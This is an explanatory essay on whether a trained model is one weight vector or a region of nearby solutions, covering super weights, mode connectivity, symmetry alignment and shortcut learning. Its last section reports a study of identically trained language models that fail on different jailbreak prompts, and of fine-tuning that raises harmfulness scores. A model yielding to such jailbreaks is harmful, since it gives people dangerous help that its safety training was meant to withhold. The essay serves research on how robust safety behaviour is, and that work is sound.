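# Is a trained model a single weight vector or a region of nearby solutions?

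## What does it mean to call a model a point or a region?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers, its weights. Its first layer takes an input, such as a sentence or image converted to numbers, multiplies those numbers by some of the weights, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function to the sums. The next layer does the same to the first layer's output, using other weights. In a language model, the last layer gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training starts with random weights, which an algorithm adjusts over many small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples. A language model's loss is high when it gives the real next token a low probability.

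A training run is one complete pass through this process. The starting weights and the order of the examples are random, so two runs of the same code on the same data normally end with different weights. A random seed is a number that fixes these random choices. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during or at the end of a run. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on new data, for instance to make a general language model refuse dangerous requests.

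For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, an early language model from Google, 25 times for two million steps each, varying only the starting weights and the order of the data. They released the 25 final checkpoints and 28 intermediate ones from each of five runs, 165 in all. Each checkpoint is a different list of numbers, but most people would call them all one model.

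Two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, and three specify a point in a room. In the same way, a list of 7 billion weights, called a weight vector, specifies one point in a space of 7 billion dimensions. The distance between two weight vectors is calculated as it is on paper or in a room, by squaring the difference in each weight, adding the squares and taking the square root.

Testers run their tests on a single checkpoint. The developer may then fine-tune it or round its weights to save memory, so the public ends up using a slightly different weight vector. If a behaviour, such as refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent, belongs to a region of nearby vectors, the old test results should mostly carry over as long as the change was small enough. If it belongs only to the tested point, every change calls for new tests, and a regulator's approval of the model applies only until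 the next update.

### Point, region or function

One reason to call a model a point is that its testers have observed only one weight vector. Any claim about that vector's neighbours is an inference, and in some models, some neighbours perform very badly. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set a single weight of Meta's Llama-7B to zero. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and the model wrote gibberish. When they kept that weight and zeroed 7,000 other unusually large ones, accuracy was still 69.2%.

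Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the effect in five models. In Mistral-7B, zeroing one weight cut accuracy on four-choice science questions from 80.3% to 25.6%, about chance. In five other models, they zeroed the largest weights and measured no change. But they chose those weights by size, whereas Yu and colleagues look for spikes in the network's internal signals, so these models may still have undiscovered super weights.

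This is good evidence that a model can be fragile in a particular direction, but weaker evidence that a working model is an isolated point. Yu and colleagues also multiplied the super weights by factors between 0 and 3, and found that some rescaled versions did very slightly better than the originals. So there are other good weight vectors even along the axis that leads to collapse. The evidence still supports a more careful version of the point view, in which a small change to the tested weights may remove a behaviour, and passing the test does not show which direction of change would do so.

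The region view goes back at least to *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997), which looked for large connected regions of weight space where the error stays small and roughly constant. Inside such a region many weights need only low precision, so the network can be described in fewer bits, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that networks with short descriptions should do better on new data. The region view also fits how people treat models in practice. Nobody chose the exact vector that training produced, a different shuffle of the data would have produced another, and engineers routinely round the weights before deployment.

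Newer evidence comes from fine-tuning. In *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Finetuned Language Models*, Gueta, Venezian and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned one language model on twelve datasets, with 20 seeds per dataset. A clustering algorithm given only the weights grouped the resulting models by dataset with 98% accuracy. Mixtures of models from the same cluster performed about as well as the models themselves, or better. All the models had started from the same pretrained weights, and their closeness depends on that. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) go further and treat the outcome of pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text, as a probability distribution over weight vectors, with the stored vector as one of many possible draws.

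A third option is to treat the model as the function it computes from inputs to outputs, and the weights as only a way of writing that function down. All weight vectors that compute the same function then count as one model. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) defines two networks as functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if f₁(x; θ₁) = f₂(x; θ₂) for every input x in the set, where θ₁ and θ₂ are their weights. The two networks can have different architectures.

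Equivalent vectors are very common. Take a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = W₂ s(W₁x),

where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and s is the fixed function, applied to each hidden unit separately. Swap two hidden units along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, and the output is the same for every x. A layer of 10 units has 3,628,800 such orderings. If s is the popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, one can also double a unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, list many more of these symmetries. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have continuous families of them: their attention layers compare pieces of text through a product of two weight tables, and any invertible change to one table can be undone in the other.

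However, the function view can treat distant weight vectors as the same model and neighbouring ones as different models. Changing one weight by a millionth will usually change some probability in a distant decimal place, which strictly speaking makes a new model. Zhao and colleagues report a theorem that, under certain conditions, two networks using the S-shaped tanh function can compute the same function only if their weights are the same up to renumbering units and flipping signs. Such a network therefore has a finite number of exact copies, none of them in its immediate neighbourhood. Taken literally, the function view is nearly as strict about small updates as the point view.

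### Three ways to draw the region

Calling a model a region requires a rule for where the region ends. The rule could use at least three criteria: training loss, benchmark score or behaviour on all inputs. A toy model with two weights shows how much the resulting regions can differ. Let the model output ax₁ + bx₂, and suppose that in every training example both inputs equal the same number x and the right answer is also x. The squared error on an example is then ((a + b − 1)x)².

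The region around a trained vector w* can be defined by training loss, as the set of all w with L(w) ≤ L(w*) + ε, where L is the training loss and ε is the extra loss one is willing to accept. With ε = 0, the toy model's region is the whole line a + b = 1, which includes the weight vectors (a, b) = (1, 0), (0, 1) and (100, −99). All three fit the training data perfectly, but on the unfamiliar input (1, 0) they output 1, 0 and 100 respectively.

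Real systems have the same problem. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, retrained production-grade systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records. Changes as arbitrary as a new random seed left the scores on ordinary held-out data equivalent, yet the resulting models behaved differently on stress tests that probed for specific weaknesses. (Separate runs may land far apart, so this does not show that behaviour varies inside one connected low-loss region. It does show that equal loss is not enough for equal behaviour.)

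Defining the region by loss also makes its size hard to interpret. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) used the rescaling trick for ReLU units to prove that, in networks with one hidden layer, every non-trivial minimum sits in a connected region of infinite volume where the error is nearly constant. Raw volume therefore cannot be used to distinguish a robust solution from a fragile one. Other researchers have instead measured flatness by the curvature of the loss, and *On the geometry of flat minima* (Josz, 2025) proposed yet another definition of "flat" almost thirty years after the idea appeared.

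Now suppose a benchmark sets the region's edge by giving the toy model the input (1, 1) and awarding a mark if the output rounds to 1. The region becomes the strip between a + b = 0.5 and a + b = 1.5. The score is constant inside the strip and drops to zero at its edges, although the squared error changes smoothly.

Something similar happens in large models. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved the weights of several language models in random directions and scored them on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. When they marked each answer right or wrong, the landscape had a flat floor with steep sides. When they used benchmarks based on the probabilities the model assigns, the floor disappeared and the landscape was smooth. Chen and colleagues argue that the floor is more than an effect of all-or-nothing marking,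 since the models often reached the same correct answer through quite different sentences. That is a fair point about the robustness of the skill, but the outputs had still changed, so anyone who cares about more than the final answer would draw a smaller region.

The strictest way to draw the region's edge is to require identical behaviour on all inputs. In the toy model this shrinks the region to a single point, since any change to a or b changes the output somewhere. A looser rule accepts outputs that are almost the same. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used such a rule, defining a region by small error and nearly identical outputs throughout. But nobody can run a network on every possible input, and their algorithm used only the training inputs to estimate how far each weight could move. A region measured that way does not guarantee anything about off-distribution behaviour, meaning behaviour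 on inputs unlike the training data.

So the same two-weight model is an infinite line, a strip or a point depending on what has to stay constant. Much of the dispute between the point view and the region view arises because people have different requirements in mind. Someone who calls the model a region while thinking of benchmark scores need not disagree with someone who calls it a point while thinking of rare inputs. The disagreement becomes factual once both specify which behaviour they mean and how much change in it they will tolerate.

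In what follows, "basin" means a low-loss region in which straight lines between solutions also stay at low loss. It does not have its dynamical-systems meaning, which is the set of starting points from which training reaches the same solution. Chen and colleagues use the word for the region where the benchmark score stays flat.

### The length of a random step

Many of the experiments on this question add random noise to the weights, and intuitions from three dimensions are a poor guide to what that does. Suppose each of d weights gets its own random change, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each squared change averages σ², so the squared length of the whole step averages dσ², and the length is about

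σ√d.

With billions of weights, the distance moved is very close to σ√d because the chance variations average out. For d = 7 billion, √d is about 84,000, so noise of σ = 0.001, which looks negligible on any one weight, moves the vector a distance of about 84. Gan and Isola used the same σ on models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, so their steps were about 22 to 179. Chen and colleagues went up to σ = 0.01 on a model of roughly 7 billion weights, a step of about 840.

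Two random steps are usually almost perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them is zero on average and typically differs from zero by about 1/√d. For 7 billion weights that is 0.000012, so the angle is usually within a thousandth of a degree of 90. A random step is also nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance, and its component along that direction is only about σ, however long the whole step is.

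This makes super weights much less puzzling. OLMo-1B, an open model with 1.28 billion weights, has two of them. Its largest weights have a magnitude of about 0.83, according to Subramanian and colleagues, so zeroing both super weights moves the weight vector by less than 1.2. Doing so raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 13 to almost 48,000. Random noise with σ = 0.001 would move the vector about 36, some thirty times as far, but would change each super weight by only around 0.001. A model could therefore survive that noise even if zeroing two weights destroys it. We can't tell much from the distance between two weight vectors about whether they behave alike unless we also know the direction.

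## Do separate training runs end in the same region?

One way to find out whether two trained networks share a low-loss region is to move in a straight line from one weight vector to the other and measure the loss along the way. The points on the line are λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B, where θ_A and θ_B are the two weight vectors and λ runs from 0 to 1. At λ = ½ every weight is the average of its two values. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds the weighted average of the losses at its ends:

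B(θ_A, θ_B) = max over λ of [ L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − λL(θ_A) − (1 − λ)L(θ_B) ].

When the barrier is close to zero, researchers call the two networks linearly mode connected, where a "mode" is a solution that training has found. Some papers, including *BUMP* (2026), subtract the plain average of the two end losses instead of the weighted average. The two versions agree if both networks have the same loss. If one network has a loss of 1, the other has a loss of 3 and the loss rises linearly between them, the weighted version gives a barrier of 0 and the plain version gives 1.

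The barrier between separate training runs is usually very large. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) averaged the weights of two versions of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Its developer, EleutherAI, trained one version on a large text collection and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. On Wikipedia text, the two versions have perplexities of about 71 and 64. Their average has a perplexity of about 36,000, not far from the roughly 50,000 that guessing at random among the model's tokens would give. If the straight line between the two versions were the only test, we would conclude that the runs ended in different regions.

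### Barriers that come from labelling

However, in 2018 two groups, Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues, found curved paths between separately trained networks along which the loss stays nearly constant, as Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) recount in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. The simplest such path has two straight segments that meet at a third weight vector, trained until the loss is low along both segments. Such a path shows that the low-loss set is connected, but not that the two networks share a basin, since the set could be a winding tunnel.

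In 2020 Frankle and colleagues trained a network for a while, copied it, and finished training the copies separately. They found straight low-loss paths between the resulting networks. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) lists shared early training as one of two settings in which straight paths commonly appear. In the other, researchers first undo the differences that symmetries have created between the two networks.

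A network with two weights shows how accounting for a symmetry can remove the barrier between two solutions. Let the output be y = abx and the correct output be x. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give y = x. Their midpoint, (0, 0), always outputs 0, so its squared loss at x = 1 is 1. Flipping the signs of both weights is a symmetry because (−a)(−b) = ab, so the output doesn't change. Applying this flip to (−1, −1) gives (1, 1), so the two solutions become the same point and there is no barrier between them.

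In this tiny network, a curved path can't avoid the barrier either, because any path from a = 1 to a = −1 has to cross a = 0, where the loss at x = 1 is again 1. Adding a second hidden unit makes a zero-loss path possible. The network is then y = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x, and the path starts with the first unit at (1, 1) and the second at (0, 0). The first unit shrinks to zero while the second grows, keeping a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ at 1. The first unit then grows back with both signs negative while the second shrinks, again keeping the sum at 1. The loss is zero along the whole path, although the straight line between the same endpoints still passes through the all-zero network and has a barrier of 1. Real networks have many spare units, so it makes sense that researchers found curved paths first.

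In larger networks, renumbering the hidden units takes the place of the sign flip. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that, if networks are wide enough, some renumbering removes the barrier between most pairs of trained solutions. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) wrote algorithms to search for this renumbering and connected separately trained image classifiers with almost no barrier. For a toy problem, they also constructed two perfect solutions that no renumbering connects in this way, so the conjecture can only be about the solutions that training tends to find. According to *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (2024), proofs exist only for very wide networks in limited settings.

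### Lining up two transformers

Transformers have more symmetries than the older image classifiers. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. One can rotate this vector freely, provided that every weight table that writes to the stream applies the rotation and every table that reads from it undoes it. The normalisation step before each layer divides the vector by its length, which a rotation does not change. (Many models use a normalisation that also subtracts the mean and rescales each coordinate. Exact algebra can move those operations into the neighbouring tables first.)

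A layer adds up the outputs of its attention heads, so the order of the heads does not matter. Each head compares tokens through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ of its query and key matrices, and, as described earlier, a matching change to W_K can cancel any invertible change M to W_Q. The value and output matrices, which determine what information a head passes on, can also change together without affecting their product, since (W_V M)(M⁻¹W_O) = W_V W_O. The rest of the layer is a feed-forward network with one hidden layer, and reordering the units in that hidden layer does not change the network's output.

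Some architectures reduce this freedom. Many recent language models mark word order with rotary position encodings, which insert a rotation between W_Q and W_K that depends on how far apart the two tokens are. M then cancels only if it commutes with all of those rotations. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) identified these matrices in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*. For a head with 128 dimensions, the number of free parameters in M falls from 16,384 to 128.

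A matching method searches these symmetries for a version of network B that lines up with network A. Weight matching uses only the weights. It pairs hidden units that have similar incoming and outgoing weights, pairs attention heads that have similar query-key and value-output products, and computes the rotation that brings the two residual streams closest together. Activation matching pairs units that respond similarly to the same inputs.

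Learned matching starts from the result of weight matching and then trains the alignment. Each step mixes A with the current version of B, measures the mixture's loss on a batch of data, and adjusts the alignment to lower that loss. Every adjustment is a symmetry, so B computes the same function throughout. Li and Shen's variant, dual learned matching, adjusts both networks.

### Barriers up to seven billion weights

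Theus and colleagues trained small vision transformers, which classify images, from four random seeds on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of tiny photographs. They also trained two six-layer GPT-2-style language models on a collection of books. Li and Shen used pairs of published Pythia and OLMo checkpoints, trained their alignments on Wikipedia articles, and measured the barriers on other articles from the same collection. The table gives the barriers on held-out data. For the Pythia and OLMo pairs, the last column gives results for the dual method.

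| Pair of networks | No alignment | Weight matching | Learned matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-100 | 2.46 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2-style models | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | not given | 0.18 |
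| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | not given | 1.53 |

Li and Shen call the 160M result near zero. A barrier of 0.18 means that, at the worst point on the line, the model typically gives the real next token about 16% less probability than the two original models do. That drop is small compared with the collapse without alignment, and it is no larger at 6.9 billion weights.

OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, does much worse. Its two versions have perplexities of about 11, but the midpoint between them has a perplexity of 52 even after alignment. Li and Shen suggest that differences in data, starting weights or the course of training may be responsible. Large vision transformers fall in between. The two original models classify 86% and 83% of images correctly, while the worst mixture after alignment classifies 69% correctly and the midpoint without alignment 0.1%.

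The search may also have missed a better alignment for OLMo. Li and Shen prove that adjusting both networks gives no lines that adjusting one could not, yet adjusting both lowered the Pythia-160M barrier from 0.27 to 0.18, because the extra freedom made the search easier. Each barrier in the table is therefore an upper limit on the barrier that the best alignment would give.

Tran and colleagues re-initialised and retrained all the attention and feed-forward layers of transformers with different seeds, then aligned the resulting models using only their weights. They found straight low-loss paths between the aligned models on small datasets, but none on ImageNet (a large image collection) or on three large text collections. As they point out, this doesn't prove that no such paths exist. Nobody has a complete list of the symmetries of a deep transformer, and there is generally no way to verify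 that an alignment is the best one.

### Width, experts and optimisers

In the *Git Re-Basin* experiments, renumbering worked on ResNet-20, a standard image classifier, only when the network was 32 times its usual width. The usual explanation was that a wider network offers more renumberings to choose from. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) left out the renumbering in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*. In four combinations of wide network and image dataset, plain averages of separately trained networks had barriers of only 0.01 to 0.09. In three of the four, weight matching made the barrier larger. Even shuffling the hidden units at random before averaging left the accuracy high.

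The result depends on two conditions. Ito and colleagues had to multiply the averaged network's output scores by a constant, which they fitted on a fifth of the test data. They also trained with strong weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, and large barriers returned when they weakened the decay.

Their explanation is that, under these conditions, only a few hidden units contribute much to the output, and two runs rarely rely on the same ones. In the toy network with two hidden units, suppose run A solves the task with the first unit, so its weights are (1, 1) and (0, 0), and run B solves it with the second, so its weights are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The average sets all four weights to ½ and outputs ½x. It still contains both solutions, each at a quarter of its strength, so doubling the output restores x. In a classifier, doubling all the scores does not change which class scores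 highest. This is quite different from the sign-flip case. The barrier is low because the solutions don't interfere with each other, which would be true even if they had little in common. A low barrier between two networks is therefore weak evidence that training found the same solution twice.

Mixture-of-experts models, which include many of the largest language models, replace a layer's feed-forward network with several parallel networks, called experts, and a gate that sets how much each contributes. Reordering the experts together with their gate weights does not change the output. In *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) put freshly initialised experts into existing transformers, trained them from several seeds, and matched the experts between runs, then the units inside them. On CIFAR-10, this cut the barrier to about a tenth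 of its unaligned size or less. However, the networks shared all their weights except those of the experts, so the experiment is closer to Frankle and colleagues' shared start than to two separate training runs.

The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that turns the loss into weight changes, also affects where training ends. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the standard AdamW with the newer Muon on small GPT-2-style models and five text datasets. Even after learned matching, the straight line between two models trained with the same optimiser had a barrier of 0.18 to 0.45. Adding one trained bend point to the path lowered the barrier to between 0.01 and 0.06.

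A bent path also connected a model trained with AdamW to one trained with Muon. Loss was 3.51 and 3.48 at the two ends and never rose above 3.55 in between. Along the path, a measure of how evenly one weight matrix spreads its effect over different directions rose from 61 to 140. Two models can therefore be connected at low loss even when their weights are structured quite differently.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that solutions are not always connected. For a network with two hidden units, they construct a dataset on which the zero-loss solutions that AdamW favours and those that Muon favours lie in separate pieces of the zero-loss set. Any path between them reaches a squared-error loss of at least ½. If the network is wide enough, the whole zero-loss set is connected, which fits the toy example, where adding a second unit made a path around the barrier possible.

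### When the alignment is trained to lower the barrier

Learned matching is not entirely circular, even though it adjusts the alignment until the barrier is low and then reports a low barrier. The adjustments cannot change what either endpoint computes, so a low barrier proves that a straight line with low loss connects some exact copy of A to some exact copy of B. Such copies might not have existed. The result applies only to the chosen copies, and the straight line between the two stored Pythia-160M checkpoints still passes through a model with a perplexity of 36,000.

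There are also many copies to choose from. In Pythia-6.9B, the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so its rotation has about 8.4 million free parameters, and the value-output maps of the model's 1,024 heads add about 16.8 million. Li and Shen trained these parameters on roughly 160 million tokens of Wikipedia text. This training leaves the two ends of the line unaffected but in effect fine-tunes every model between them.

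Li and Shen's own measurements suggest that the alignment learned something about Wikipedia. The two ends of the Pythia-6.9B path have perplexities of 13.2 and 13.0. A tenth of the way in from either end, the perplexity is 9.7 or 9.8, far better than either original model. Without alignment, it is 16.2 and 15.0 at the same points. Sharing a region would not by itself be expected to make a mixture of nine parts A and one part B so much better at predicting Wikipedia. The barrier formula misses this improvement because it compares the middle of the path only with the ends. Measured from the low points near the ends, the barrier is about 0.5 rather than 0.18.

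Benchmark results support the same conclusion. Pythia-1B answers 84% of the questions in SciQ, a four-choice science test, and 57% of those in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. After dual matching, the merged model scores 64% and 37%, which is better than the unaligned average (36% and 29%) but well below the original models. Li and Shen attribute the gap to limited training on data that included no such questions. That may be right, but if the aligned models lay in one region where this skill survives, the alignment should not have required training on such questions.

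The case for a shared solution is much stronger in Theus and colleagues' small networks. Weight matching doesn't use the loss, yet it removed 79% of the CIFAR-10 barrier and 64% of the GPT-2 one. Learned matching then left the pairing of heads and hidden units almost unchanged and mostly refined the rotation. When the learned alignment started from weight matching, the barrier on test images vanished within one or two passes through the data, but when it was trained from scratch, a barrier remained after 15. If a trainable alignment could connect any two networks, the starting point would probably matter less, so these runs seem to have found much the same solution under different labels. Weight matching achieves almost nothing in Li and Shen's Pythia models, so this argument doesn't extend to them.

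A useful control would be to align networks that nobody expects to share a solution and measure how low the barrier gets. Li and Shen come closest to this with two 1.8-billion-weight models, one trained on educational web pages and the other on the Pile, the broad collection used to train Pythia. Dual matching lowered the barrier between them from 7.50 to 0.55, which is higher than for any Pythia model except the 14M one but much lower than for the two OLMo models. The barrier therefore does not closely track how similar the training data is, and without a test on a more mismatched pair, it is hard to judge how impressive 0.18 is.

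Adding a third network makes the test stricter. If A, B and C share a region, then aligning B and C to A should also flatten the loss along the line from B to C. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) reports that it did not when the alignment used renumbering alone, and that an extended algorithm that aligned each network with all the others failed too. These failures matter for the original conjecture. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that its formal version requires one renumbering per network that works with every partner, whereas pairwise matching can use a different one for each pair.

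Learned alignments may be especially prone to this problem, which Theus and colleagues describe as overfitting to the local shape of the loss. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) finds that methods trained on the loss work on different principles from methods based on the weights, and that the difference matters for three or more networks.

Low barriers between pairs of solutions could also come from a star-shaped region, which *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* proposes as an alternative. In a star, straight low-loss lines connect a central solution to all the others, but two outer solutions may have a barrier between them. Li and Shen tested only pairs, and Theus and colleagues leave the alignment of three or more transformers to future work, so neither set of experiments can distinguish a star from a single basin.

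## Do connected models behave the same way on unfamiliar inputs?

In the earlier two-weight model, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the two inputs always match during training, and every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 has zero loss. Suppose x₁ represents the shape of an animal in a photograph and x₂ represents the background, and every cow in the training photographs stands on grass. The solution (1, 0) uses only the shape and (0, 1) uses only the background, with no loss barrier between them.

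On the input (1, −1), where shape and background conflict, the first solution outputs 1 and the second outputs −1. Moving a fraction t of the way from the first to the second gives a model with weights (1 − t, t) and output 1 − 2t, so the output falls steadily from 1 to −1 along the path. A flat, connected region of zero loss can therefore contain models that give opposite outputs on the same unfamiliar input.

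More training with plain gradient descent doesn't change the model's output for (1, −1), which is w₁ − w₂. The training loss depends only on w₁ + w₂, so its slope is the same with respect to both weights. Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, so it changes both by equal amounts and their difference keeps its starting value. For example, starting weights of (0.3, −0.1) lead to (0.7, 0.3), and the output is 0.4 before and after training. This output depends only on the random seed, not on the training data.

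### Two heuristics from one pretrained BERT

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) looked for this kind of difference in 100 models that other researchers had fine-tuned from the same pretrained BERT. The models were fine-tuned on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence implies another. Each model's random seed set only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a new output layer.

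They tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect when models use shortcuts. "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog" but not "The dog was scared by the cat". A model that only checks for shared words labels both as implied. The HANS scores below cover pairs where the words match but the first sentence doesn't imply the second, so a low score means the model relies heavily on the shortcut.

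To compare two models, Juneja and colleagues used the convexity gap, which is the largest loss barrier on any segment of the straight line between them:

CG(θ_A, θ_B) = max over β and γ of B(γθ_A + (1 − γ)θ_B, βθ_A + (1 − β)θ_B),

where B is the loss barrier defined earlier and β and γ run from 0 to 1. It catches cases where the loss dips near the ends and then rises in the middle, as on the aligned Pythia-6.9B path.

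A clustering algorithm given only these gaps, measured on ordinary MNLI sentences, split the models into two groups. The 12 models in the smaller group averaged 9.6% on HANS and the other 88 averaged 30.1%, although the groups scored 83.9% and 84.4% on MNLI. The smaller group largely ignored word order. The larger group was more sensitive to grammar but predicted entailment whenever the hypothesis appeared as a grammatical unit inside the premise. Such a model would wrongly predict that "If the dog barked, the cat ran" entails "The dog barked."

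Juneja and colleagues also checked whether the poor models were simply in sharper minima. They measured how far the loss could rise when an optimiser moved each weight by around 0.00001, and this sharpness predicted HANS accuracy much less well than cluster membership did. They also tracked the clusters during training on a second task, recognising duplicate questions. Models near the boundary sometimes drifted towards the better group, but those deep inside the worse group moved further in, so longer training would probably not have helped them.

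This is good evidence that barriers can track differences in behaviour, but the relationship is loose. Scores in the larger group had a standard deviation of 11 points, so models scoring 19% and 41% would both be typical. Distance between weight vectors also predicted HANS accuracy well. On the duplicate-question task, the clusters matched ordinary validation scores better than diagnostic scores, which suggests that they partly reflect general quality. When Juneja and colleagues repeated the MNLI experiment with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with longer pretraining, they found barriers of similar size but no clear clusters.

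They also found curved paths between models from different groups along which the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant. On HANS, the loss rose to a peak along those paths. The two groups were therefore connected through models with low MNLI loss, but some of those models generalised worse than the better endpoint.

### Shared invariances

"Behaves the same way on unfamiliar inputs" is vague, since two models never agree on everything. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, made it more precise. They suppose that independent attributes, such as shape and background, generate each input. A model is invariant to an attribute if randomising that attribute does not raise its loss. Let I(θ) be the set of attributes to which the model with weights θ is invariant. Two models are mechanistically similar if

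I(θ_A) = I(θ_B).

In the two-weight example, (1, 0) is invariant to the background, (0, 1) is invariant to the shape, and any model strictly between them is invariant to neither. These three kinds of model have the same training loss but are mechanistically dissimilar from one another. The definition of mechanistic similarity depends on which attributes one lists, and it excludes differences that don't affect the loss.

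Lubana and colleagues added a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs, whose position indicated the correct class. They trained one ResNet-18 image classifier on pictures with the box and another on pictures without it. Moving the box to a random position sharply reduced the first model's accuracy but left the second's unchanged. The two models were therefore mechanistically dissimilar, yet curved paths of low loss connected them. The loss did not stay low along a straight path, even after the researchers renumbered the hidden units to line the networks up. A curved path trained to keep the loss low on one version of the data also did not keep it low on the others.

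Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two trained solutions are mechanistically dissimilar if no straight low-loss path connects them, even after allowing for symmetries. They prove this for a network with one hidden layer and simplified data, and support it with experiments in other settings.

A straight low-loss path does not guarantee similar mechanisms, as the two-weight example shows. Training loss in that example depends only on the sum of the weights, whereas the invariances depend on each weight separately. Lubana and colleagues make the same point about linear models in general. They add that, in their simplified setting, two mechanisms need similar complexity for a straight path to exist. A box in a fixed place is much easier to detect than a cat, which may be why loss did not stay low along the straight paths in their experiments. Two models that rely on equally simple shortcuts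 might have no loss barrier between them.

If a barrier marks a change of mechanism, a developer might remove a shortcut by training a model until a barrier separates it from its old weights. Lubana and colleagues tried this with connectivity-based fine-tuning, which trains on 2,500 clean pictures while creating a barrier between the new weights and the old ones. It also makes the network's internal responses to pictures with the box more similar to its responses to pictures without it. The table gives accuracy, in percent, for models whose original training data had the box in 70% of pictures. In the last column, the picture is random and only the box indicates the class, so a model that ignores the box should score about 10.

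| Method | No box | Correct box | Box in random place | Random picture, correct box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, small steps | 74.9 | 98.8 | 16.3 | 91.1 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 73.2 | 69.2 | 72.3 | 8.6 |
| The same without the barrier term | 75.9 | 90.0 | 72.1 | 18.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that appeared to work well on clean pictures but still relied on the box whenever there was one. The barrier term helped reduce this reliance, but the method removed most of it even without the term. The experiment therefore supports a link between barriers and mechanisms, but it doesn't establish that crossing a barrier is necessary to change a model's mechanism.

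### Language models that differ only in their seed

Both studies used small models and shortcuts the researchers already knew about. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether two language models with the same safety training fail on the same prompts, which is closer to what developers worry about. The team started with 75 pretrained models of a billion weights each, covering 25 collections of pretraining data with three seeds per collection. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which made 150 models. They then collected 20 answers from every model to each of about 3,200 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

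For each pair of models, they correlated how often each one failed to refuse each prompt, correcting for the noise of having only 20 answers.

| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretrained weights | 0.984 |
| Pretraining data and seed, but separate runs | 0.844 |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 |

Repeating pretraining thus changed the pattern of failures much more than repeating safety training did, and using different data as well made little further difference. The most surprising result is in the second row, which comes from one data collection. Those runs began with identical weights and saw the same examples in the same order, but they agreed only slightly more than runs with different seeds. They differed only in hardware, software and tiny variations in the chips' arithmetic.

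A correlation of 0.811 is still high, partly because some prompts are hard for every model. On a subset of prompts, Chang and colleagues subtracted the average strength of each attack and the average difficulty of each request. The gap in correlation between models with the same pretrained weights and models with only the same data then grew from 0.210 to 0.525. The most effective type of attack stayed the same in 67% of pairs after a new round of safety training, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run.

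These results fit the idea that models fine-tuned from shared weights stay in one region and behave alike, while separate runs end up in regions with different weaknesses. Chang and colleagues did not measure loss barriers, so they did not test this idea directly. The near-perfect agreement was in which prompts succeeded. The overall failure rate still varied between models, and the order of the safety-training examples explained 19% of that variation.

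Fine-tuning without a safety goal can cause larger differences in behavior. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares five models for each setting, trained on the same data with different seeds. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with about a billion weights had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Part of that difference comes from randomness in generating the answers.

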